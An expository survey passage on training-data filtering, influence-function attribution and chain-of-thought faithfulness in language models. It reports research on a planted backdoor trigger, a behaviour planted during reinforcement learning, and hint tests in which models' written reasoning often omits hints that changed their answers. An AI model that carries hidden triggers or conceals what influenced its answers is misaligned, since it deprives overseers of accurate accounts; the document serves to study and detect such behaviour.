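Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) describe a general version of this design in *Under the Influence*. They split a corpus into $D_X$, the examples with some property $X$, and $D_{base}$, the rest. They train a full model on both parts and a filtered model on $D_{base}$ alone, then test both models on the same minimal pairs. If the full model prefers the acceptable sentence and the filtered model does not, they attribute that preference to $D_X$.

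Removing a large share of the training text may make a model worse at questions of every kind. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document that mentioned both terms of certain factual questions. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues put this at 30% of the corpus in *Rewriting History* (2025). To account for the effect of losing so much text, researchers can train a control model on a corpus with the same amount of other material removed.

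*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses such a control in testing whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. One version of the Persian corpus omits sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact, such as a country and its capital. A stricter version omits every sentence that names the subject. The control corpus omits sentences at random but keeps all that mention a subject or object from the test. If only the models trained on the first two versions fail on the facts, a general shortage of Persian text is unlikely to be the cause.

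It also helps to test both models on items that should not need the removed text. Let $A_r$ be the accuracy of the model that lost random text and $A_f$ the accuracy of the filtered model, on target items $T$ and control items $C$. The effect of the filter is then

$$[A_r(T) - A_f(T)] - [A_r(C) - A_f(C)].$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the target items and from 75% to 73% on the control items, the effect is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points.

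### Random variation and leaky filters

Training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the data, so two models trained on the same text will differ. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across random seeds. The difference between one run of each model then has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points, even if the filter has no effect. With five runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.9 points.

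Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and got different results. They attribute this to how training divides work among graphics processors. In one experiment, they selected multiple-choice questions that OLMo 2 7B had just learned to answer, then retrained it on unchanged data. The retrained model answered only 78.0% to 84.8% of them correctly, depending on the benchmark. A researcher who compared only the original model with one retrained without certain documents would have wrongly attributed this drop of 15 to 22 points to the missing documents. Repeated runs on the original data are therefore the null baseline for this kind of experiment.

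The filter is harder to check. A filter that misses some copies of the same information may have little effect, because the remaining copies can substitute for those removed, as redundant cues in a prompt can. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) asked people to check a program that reversed the word order of particular constructions in English and Japanese. The program handled between 54% and 96% of the relevant cases (its *recall*), depending on the construction. Preparing the text had also removed capital letters and punctuation, so the researchers made baseline corpora with the same changes but normal word order.

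Facts are difficult to filter because one person or place can go by many names. A search for "Barack Obama" will miss a sentence that only says "the 44th President". *LMEnt* (2025) labels the people, places and other entities mentioned in a training corpus, and reports that these labels give better estimates of how often a fact appears than text searches do.

### Grammar without examples

"A beautiful five days" is a rare construction that combines an article, an adjective, a numeral and a noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found that models trained on modest amounts of text learned this construction even when the training data contained no genuine instances of it. They concluded that the models learned it through related constructions. Sentences like "five days is enough", which treat a plural as a single unit, might help.

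In the same year, Patil and colleagues filtered an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus to remove examples of a range of the grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs described earlier. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Patil's team also concluded that models generalise from indirect evidence.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on far more text, up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed English. They filtered four phenomena out of the training data in turn. One was negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Another concerned questions, tested with pairs such as "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?". The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the acceptable sentence.

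| Training tokens | Polarity items, full model (%) | Polarity items, filtered (%) | Questions, full model (%) | Questions, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| 130 million | 41.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 44.5 |

With the two larger corpora, filtering lowered accuracy to around chance or below for three of the four phenomena. The exception was the contrast between sentences such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars". The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples of the first construction, and that this construction is easy to learn.

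Chance is a poor baseline, though. The smallest models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than the grammar biased them toward the unacceptable sentence. Length may have contributed, because the models' preferences were measured by total sentence probability, which tends to be lower for longer sentences, and "not" makes the acceptable sentence in the example above one word longer. The filtered model is a better baseline because it is tested on the same pairs and is subject to the same biases.

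The filtered models also improved with more training text. Their accuracy on polarity items rose from 18% to 54%, although the filter had removed the sentences meant to teach the pattern. Examples the filter missed could explain some of this rise, and there were only 100 pairs, but we would also expect a rise if models learn partly from indirect evidence. The data therefore show that the models depend strongly on direct examples, but are also consistent with Misra and Mahowald's conclusion.

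### Inserting an invented word

Researchers can also add a word that no corpus contains, which avoids the problem of missed examples. Misra and Kim showed models an invented verb in a single sentence, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy", and measured the probability the models then assigned to the verb in the other structure, as in "She pilked mommy the ball". They varied the sentence that introduced the verb. Any difference in the result must come from that sentence, because the models had no other exposure to "pilk".

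In 2024, Oba and colleagues used invented words to compare direct and indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues give the example of an invented noun whose gender a model has to learn. Direct evidence has the form "[word] loves herself", which matches the test sentence. Indirect evidence has the form "[word] helping the child loves herself", where the same grammatical link spans a longer phrase. The models learned from direct evidence but failed to generalise from indirect evidence, which seems to contradict the filtering studies.

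Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the successes in the filtering studies may partly reflect leftover pairings of nearby words, which could keep accuracy modestly above chance even if a model hasn't learned the construction. Invented words have no such pairings, so if this is right, experiments that use them are a more accurate test of whether a model has learned it.

But the two designs also involve different tasks. A model trained without the phrase "a beautiful five days" has still been trained on many sentences containing "beautiful", "five" and "days", so it only has to combine familiar words in a new way. With an invented noun, the model has to learn a fact about that noun from the few sentences containing it. It might handle "herself" correctly with familiar nouns and still fail because it has learned too little about the new one. To decide between these explanations, researchers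 could add many more indirect examples of the invented word, or remove the leftover word pairings from a filtered corpus and see whether accuracy falls to that of a model trained with no relevant evidence.

### Removing the text behind a fact

To avoid training whole models from scratch, Nadkarni and colleagues started from early saved versions of OLMo 2 with one and seven billion parameters. They changed the next batch of training documents and repeated only that stretch of training, five times for each condition. They chose facts that the original model had first got right at the end of the stretch, such as the capital of France. They replaced relevant documents with unrelated ones from the following batch to keep the amount of text the same.

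Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", lowered accuracy on the targeted facts, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term completely prevented the learning of those facts. This affected 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 5% for the first replacement, but accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the loss was specific to the facts whose terms had been removed.

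The models may have learned the facts that survived the milder change from text that stated them, since they had already trained on earlier batches that the researchers left unchanged. In the reverse experiment, moving relevant documents into an earlier batch made the models learn some, but not all, of the facts sooner.

The researchers used the same approach to study gender bias. The models had been better at identifying who a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for that person's profession. Swapping the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions narrowed this accuracy gap in both models.

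Sindlinger and colleagues kept facts out of the training data from the start. They used 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested 3,221 facts whose two terms occurred together at least ten times. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed the sentences containing both terms, and also those containing just one if that term was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

This small net change combines much larger gains and losses. The full model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of these wrong. It still got the other 400 or so right without the most obvious text to learn them from. Given the totals, it must also have got roughly 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. They suggest that once "Warsaw" is rare in the training data, the model no longer gives it instead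 of "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. However, they trained each model with only one seed, so some of the gains and losses may be random. A second full model with a different seed would have shown how many facts change without any filtering.

In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph and colleagues also found that models recalled some facts whose terms were not found together in the training text. Sindlinger and colleagues report two explanations from that study. A model may favour certain answers whatever the question, or it may transfer what it has learned from related facts. For example, it might guess a person's birthplace from an Italian surname. A correct guess would count as recall on a benchmark but would not show that the model had stored the fact.

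Even when removing the sentences erases an answer, the model may not have learned the relation they state. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes training existing models further on invented facts, each stated in ten different ways. The models mostly learned which names appear together, and negating a statement had little effect on the probability they assigned to the associated name. Filtering can show that an association came from certain sentences, but showing that the model understands the relation requires other questions, including negated ones.

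### Removing the names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) kept the sentences in the training text but replaced every name of a person, place or organisation that their software recognised with a placeholder such as PERSON184. The numbers were assigned afresh in each document. They trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and the other on the anonymised text. On LAMA, a set of factual questions, the largest model trained on the original text scored 40.3% without any supporting text, and its counterpart trained on the anonymised text scored 3.8%.

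Part of this collapse may come from the test, because the researchers anonymised the test questions by default too, and a question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered without a passage about that person. For one 1.7-billion-parameter model, they also varied the share of recognised names replaced in training. Average accuracy without supporting text was 34.1% with no names replaced, 20.9% with half replaced, 9.0% with three quarters replaced and 2.9% with all replaced. This steady decline fits the idea that models learn facts through names, unless it just reflects how many names were missing from the test questions.

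A check of 50 documents suggested that the software had missed 10–13% of the names. The low scores suggest that the models learned little from these leaks, perhaps because the missed names were mostly rare, as the researchers believe. The researchers also trained models on text with randomly masked tokens or shuffled names, but they scored these controls on reading and calibration, not on recall. The shuffled names would have been a particularly good control for recall, because those models would have been trained on the names in the questions, but with the facts about them scrambled.

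When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the anonymised models did at least as well as the ordinary ones. After training on 20 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter anonymised model correctly answered 56.7% of questions from the reading test SQuAD, compared with 49.8% for its ordinary counterpart. Without the passages, the anonymised model scored 1.9% and the ordinary one 27.5%. Models evidently did not need to learn facts about named entities to learn to read about them, at least if they saw placeholders in both training and testing. This would be difficult to establish with an ordinary model, because it can always draw on memorised facts while it reads.

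### Cost and model size

Testing each new hypothesis requires training at least one more model, or several if the researchers use different random seeds. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 hours on a modern graphics processor, although their models are tiny by current standards and they used only one seed for each. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, and few people outside the companies that build them could filter the data and repeat the training.

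Comparisons that use less compute support narrower conclusions. Nadkarni and colleagues reran only 150 steps at a time for their seven-billion-parameter model, so their results describe how a model picks up facts early in training, not what the finished model depends on. Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, but its accuracy when given no supporting text fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, so later training is a poor substitute for leaving the information out from the start.

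It is also unclear whether results from small models apply to large ones. A small model may perform too poorly for filtering to have a visible effect. Sindlinger and colleagues' full model, trained on 68 million tokens, chose correctly between sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" only 58.1% of the time, and the filtered model did 3.6 points better. A much larger corpus contains more indirect evidence, which could make the removed examples less important, but a filter can also miss more of those examples. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

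## Tracing an output to training examples

Retraining a model without certain sentences is practical only when researchers already suspect that those sentences influence the output. To search a whole corpus this way, they would have to retrain the model once for each example, leaving out only that example each time, a procedure called *leave-one-out retraining*. One of the corpora that Sindlinger and colleagues used contains about 146 million sentences, so leave-one-out retraining would require about 146 million training runs.

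*Influence functions* estimate the outcome of each run from the finished model. They come from statistics, where Frank Hampel described them in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

### The formula and its parts

A model's *loss* $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly it predicts a text $z$ when its weights are $\theta$. The goal of training is to find the weights $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples. At those weights, a tiny change that lowered the loss on some examples would raise it just as much on others. Removing an example upsets this balance, so retraining without it would give slightly different weights.

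Let $z$ be the removed example and $z'$ the *query*, a text whose prediction we want to explain, such as "Paris is the capital of France". The estimated increase in the loss on $z'$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z', \theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*).$$

The factor on the right is the training gradient, which describes how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight. It gives the direction in which removing $z$ pushes the weights. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure its curvature. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives how far the weights would move, which is far in directions where the average loss hardly changes and very little where it rises steeply. The query gradient on the left converts that movement into a change in the loss on $z'$.

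Researchers usually drop the $1/n$, which is the same for every example, and call the rest the influence score. A positive score means the model would predict the query less well without $z$.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ every time. Its loss on a number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. If it trains on ten numbers that average 5, the best weight is $\theta^* = 5$, and the curvature of the loss is 1. If one of the ten numbers is 14, its gradient is $5 - 14 = -9$. The gradient for a query of 6 is $5 - 6 = -1$. Removing the 14 would therefore increase the loss on the query by an estimated $(-1)(-9)/10 = 0.9$.

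The other nine numbers average 4, so removing the 14 raises the loss on the query from 0.5 to 2, an increase of 1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change. With ten thousand numbers instead of ten, removing one would be a tiny change, and the estimate would be much closer.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction from there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, so the inverse Hessian may not exist or may give misleading results.

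Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature so that it can be inverted. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bae and colleagues that such fixes move the score away from the leave-one-out effect. For this reason, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets influence as how strongly a trained model's preferences respond when a sentence gets more weight, not as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do.

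Leave-one-out retraining may also be the wrong target, even if its results could be calculated exactly. Two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of removing any single sentence, and a sentence may seem unimportant only because another one states the same fact.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. The smaller of the two architectures that Sindlinger and colleagues trained has 124.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 16 quadrillion entries. They compared three methods that avoid computing the Hessian. All three compress the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve the angles between gradients, and rescale them to the same length.

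*Gradient similarity*, or GradSim, ignores curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix, so an example scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's.

*TrackStar* (Chang et al., 2025) estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It gives less weight to directions that are prominent in many gradients, since these would otherwise dominate every ranking.

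*K-FAC* approximates the curvature of each layer separately, as a product of two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's input activations and the other from the gradients at its output. In theory, K-FAC should be the most faithful of the three, but it takes more computation. A variant called EK-FAC corrects the result with another pass over the data, though in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests the correction hardly changed the rankings.

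### Facts and procedures in large models

Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They argued in 2025 that procedural knowledge in the training data, or knowledge of how to carry out a task, drives reasoning in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions, Ruis and colleagues' 500 highest-scoring documents included documents supporting the fact in only 30–55% of cases.

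Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving documents that state a fact. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it cannot distinguish a document that taught the model a fact from one that repeated what the model already knew.

It is therefore unclear whether these results count against influence functions. The scores may have failed to identify the documents the model learned the fact from, or the model may have learned it mostly from documents that don't state it. To tell which, researchers need training examples that they know affected the model's output.

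### Recovering examples that retraining has confirmed

Sindlinger and colleagues got such examples from their filtered-corpus experiments. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They then computed influence scores for the full model on a sample of about five million training sentences and checked whether the sentences the filter had picked out ranked highest.

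They ranked the sentences by a contrast,

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the correct test sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one. Subtracting removes influence that the two have in common, such as that of sentences about boys on "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The table gives the average share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the grammatical phenomenon, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

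| Phenomenon | Test pairs | GradSim (%) | TrackStar (%) | K-FAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Polarity items such as "anymore" | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC performed best on all four phenomena. The researchers describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but it did far better than TrackStar on questions.

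Some of the differences between phenomena may come from the filters. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the question filter selected were of the intended type, compared with 93% for the filter behind the first row. A method that found the right questions could still score lower because the filter mislabelled them.

For facts, the researchers counted a sentence as a hit only if it named both terms, such as "Paris" and "France". At most 35% of the top ten sentences were hits for the model trained on general text, and at most 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind. The 26% is far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the Wikipedia facts together made up only 1.2% of that corpus.

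BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. The reflexive score means little, because the researchers identified reflexives by the words themselves, and a word like "himself" is the only difference between the two test sentences. The contrast put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so a sentence about France that never mentions Paris scored about as well as one that names both. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

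For reflexives and polarity items, the influence method K-FAC recovered far fewer of the relevant sentences when the researchers used only the correct sentence instead of contrasting it with an incorrect one. Somebody who wants to explain an ordinary output would therefore have to write a suitable incorrect alternative first.

Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that most of the other high-ranking sentences, which lacked the target property, were indirectly relevant to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could support "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained only one of the two terms, and 19% contained both. This is weaker evidence than the hits, because they chose the categories after inspecting the results and did not retrain the model without these sentences. However, their filter had also removed some sentences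 with just one term, so some of the apparent misses may have helped the model learn the fact.

About 22% of the top ten training examples for these facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Most of the fragments contained a correct name, but they hardly explain how the model learned the fact.

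### Gradient size as a rival explanation

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in the training data, just as others have planted cues in inputs to test word scores. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) did this in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and becomes more likely to write ones like those that earned high rewards. The goal was to make Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, reply to "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", both invented words. After ten worked examples to start the habit, the model trained for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, half of its answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

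Here, an attribution method should find the answers that received the bonus. In a closely matched earlier set-up, Nautiyal removed such answers and retrained the model, which made it 15 to 35 percentage points less likely to produce the word. Removing the same number of random answers had no effect.

Between 38% and 42% of the answers the attribution methods ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any reference to "QZXBT", gave 39% to 42%, or 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs.

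This is because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all get the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps in which it was active tended to have larger gradients. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps in which the model had learned something, every method, including random ranking, scored within about three points of chance. The methods had identified the steps in which training changed the model, but not the answers that taught it the word.

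They were unlikely to do better, because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient per step, so all answers in a step got the same score. He then generated new answers from saved versions of the model and computed a gradient for each one. An answer's average log-probability, a rough measure of fluency, predicted whether it contained "QZXBT" at least as well as any gradient method did on the same answers.

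After he corrected for fluency, the gradient method's AUROC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When he generated new answers from the second run's model, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone with a single run and a single set of answers could therefore have concluded either that the method works or that it does little better than chance.

In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone aligned with a target gradient taken from real answers that contained the word. It did not align with a target gradient made by placing the word at the start of a reply. These results come from one small model and one invented word, but other studies can easily include gradient size as a null baseline.

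### Which output to explain

An influence score estimates a training example's effect on one number, which researchers have to choose. When a model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its answer, they could use the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation, the logit of the chosen answer, or that answer's lead over its closest competitor. They usually use the loss. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that different choices can lead to very different rankings of training examples, even without approximation error. They used a simple image classifier, for which they could compute the effects accurately.

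They then trained Qwen3-8B on science questions after corrupting some training examples. Some had wrong answers, and others had explanations that belonged to different questions. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well each ranking separated the corrupted examples from the rest.

The attribution methods found wrong answers with areas of 0.64 to 0.94 when they used the answer's logit or its lead, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they used the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where GradSim reached an area of 0.60 with it and 0.24 with the answer's lead.

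Another experiment used a backdoor, a trigger that led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts. The training data also included harmless examples with the same trigger in other contexts. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over several saved versions of the model, found the harmful examples with an area under the curve of 0.87 when it used the answer's logit. The area was 0.48 with the loss on the whole response and 0.10 with the explanation loss, which is no better than a random ranking.

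To check that these examples had caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues removed the 10% that TracIn ranked highest by the answer's logit and retrained the model. The trigger's success rate on the prompts meant to activate it fell from 80.9% to about 5%, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. The choice of attribution method also mattered, since the three other methods reached areas of only 0.18 to 0.22 with the same logit.

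Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different effects. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods that use gradients, activations, text embeddings or shared words. Their rankings agreed moderately when the methods used the same kind of information, but only weakly when they used different kinds.

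### Averaging over whole documents

Influence scores for documents usually average over every token, although only a few tokens may state the fact in question. To study this, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a particular value, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. The model could have learned these facts only from the researchers' documents, so the correct attribution was known.

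When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents, but with 50 documents per fact it recovered less than 10%. With the same change, EK-FAC's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that looked like the test question but concerned unrelated functions reduced TRAK's rate almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented function names were easy to search for.

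The usual loss makes the problem worse. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, then

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

where $L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. A token that the model has learned to predict confidently therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it is the token that states the fact.

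Yu and colleagues tried two remedies: using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test of a simple gradient method, the original version recovered 1% of the right documents. Selecting ten tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds to 35%, and doing both to 100%. Across six methods and all their datasets, the combination improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

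The log-odds remedy also worked on an existing set of real facts. The researchers removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% for TRAK with log-odds, compared with 8% without it. For EK-FAC, accuracy fell by 46% with both remedies, compared with 30% with neither. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so its large benefit on invented facts may not carry over to ordinary text.

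Using log-odds has a theoretical drawback, because the model was trained on the usual loss and the score no longer estimates the effect of removing a document from that training. But the finished model's small gradients are also a poor guide to what a document contributed earlier, before the model had learned the fact. The retraining results are a good reason to prefer log-odds in this case, even though the formula has a weaker theoretical basis.

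### Removing or rewriting high-scoring examples

A high influence score is an estimate that giving a training example slightly more weight would make the chosen output more likely. It does not show that the example states the relevant fact, or that other examples could not have taught the same thing. It also does not show that the model would have behaved differently without the example, which researchers can test by removing high-scoring examples and retraining.

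Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena with five small models trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, from those their filter had not identified as containing it. In every case, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used to compute the scores.

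The effect was also specific, since removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3. This supports Sindlinger and colleagues' view that sentences without the target property can matter. For a few phenomena, however, the filter removed a construction only when it contained particular words, so some of the supposedly indirect evidence may have been the same construction with other words.

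Removal was less effective in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, where Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They computed influence scores for the examples used to fine-tune four open models with one to seven billion parameters. Deleting high-scoring examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

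They then kept the same prompts and rewrote the responses. The models declined more often when trained on refusals and less often when trained on direct answers. Both effects were larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. New training on the prompts selected using the scores could therefore change the behaviour, but this does not show that the original responses had caused it.

Redundancy may explain the contrast with the backdoor experiment. Li and colleagues' poisoned examples were presumably the only source of the backdoor, so removing most of them left the model with few examples to learn it from. A model can learn to decline questions from many fine-tuning examples, and perhaps from its original training, so deleting a few of those examples may have little effect.

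The successful removals also involved large groups of examples, 60,000 sentences in one study and a tenth of the training set in the other. These removals show that the groups mattered, but not how much any one example contributed. This limits one proposed use of influence scores, paying the owners of training data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong scores could lead to unfair compensation, and an author who claimed payment for a single article would have only that article's score as evidence.

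## Testing a model's own account of what it used

Influence scores require a model's weights and a search through its training data. Asking the model why it gave an answer takes only one more prompt, and a doctor or a patient can read the reply without knowing any machine learning. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* looks like a record of how they got there.

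Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt a model's account of what it used. They argue that a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, without access to the process behind its prediction. That may be too strong, since later tokens can draw on activations computed for earlier ones, but ordinary training does little to make a model's reports of those activations accurate. Training does make explanations coherent, and people often find them persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. We therefore need independent evidence of what an answer relied on to judge the model's account.

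### Adding a hint

The most common check is to add a hint to the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes how this works. Researchers record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then pick one of the other options at random, say C. They add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and run the model again. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the explanation mentions the professor. The score is the share of these switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

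Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning contained no mention of them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hints to questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Young reports that when a hint had influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

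Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hints, using 498 questions from the two collections. Among the 10,276 answers that a hint changed, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones, because they depend on how researchers decide whether an explanation acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

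The rates also depend on whether researchers read the reasoning or the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But final answers may leave out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search can't distinguish models that follow a hint from those that mention it and reject it.

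### Answers that would have changed anyway

The hint test assumes that the hint caused the switch. Some answers change after any edit, so the test needs a null baseline. Suppose an irrelevant added sentence would change 15% of a model's answers, spread evenly over the three other options. By chance, 5% of all answers would then move to the hinted option. If 20% move there when researchers add the hint, a quarter of those switches may have nothing to do with the hint's content. A model that mentioned the hint exactly when it mattered would then score 75% instead of 100%.

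*CRoS* (2026) describes a version of the test that makes such coincidences less likely. The hints all suggest wrong answers, and the researchers use only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a model that makes an unrelated mistake is much less likely to arrive at the hinted answer than if it were choosing from a short list. But the result covers only misleading hints, and a model may treat helpful ones differently. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

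### Altering the written reasoning

Another test checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. The change led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and to choose 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%.

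They ran this test on eight sets of multiple-choice questions with a 175-billion-parameter model. They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning there. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's.

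Lanham and colleagues also paraphrased the reasoning, which hardly affected accuracy, and replaced it with strings of dots, which gave no improvement over answering directly. The benefit of the reasoning is therefore unlikely to have come from information hidden in its phrasing or from extra computation alone. These results do not show that the model followed the stated steps, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of its actual reasoning.

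*LIFT* (2025) describes a graded version of the altered-step test. The score is the log-probability of the original answer after the original reasoning minus its log-probability after the altered reasoning. If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, even if the model still gives the same answer.

If a model gives the same answer after a reasoning step is altered or removed, that is weak evidence that the reasoning was a pretence. A model that solved the problem may be able to work out the step again, which makes the written step redundant. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that this redundancy can reverse the test. They compared human judgments of 633 pieces of reasoning with a measure of how much deleting each step changes the answer's probability. A higher value should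 indicate more faithful reasoning, but the measure's AUROC was 0.349, clearly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

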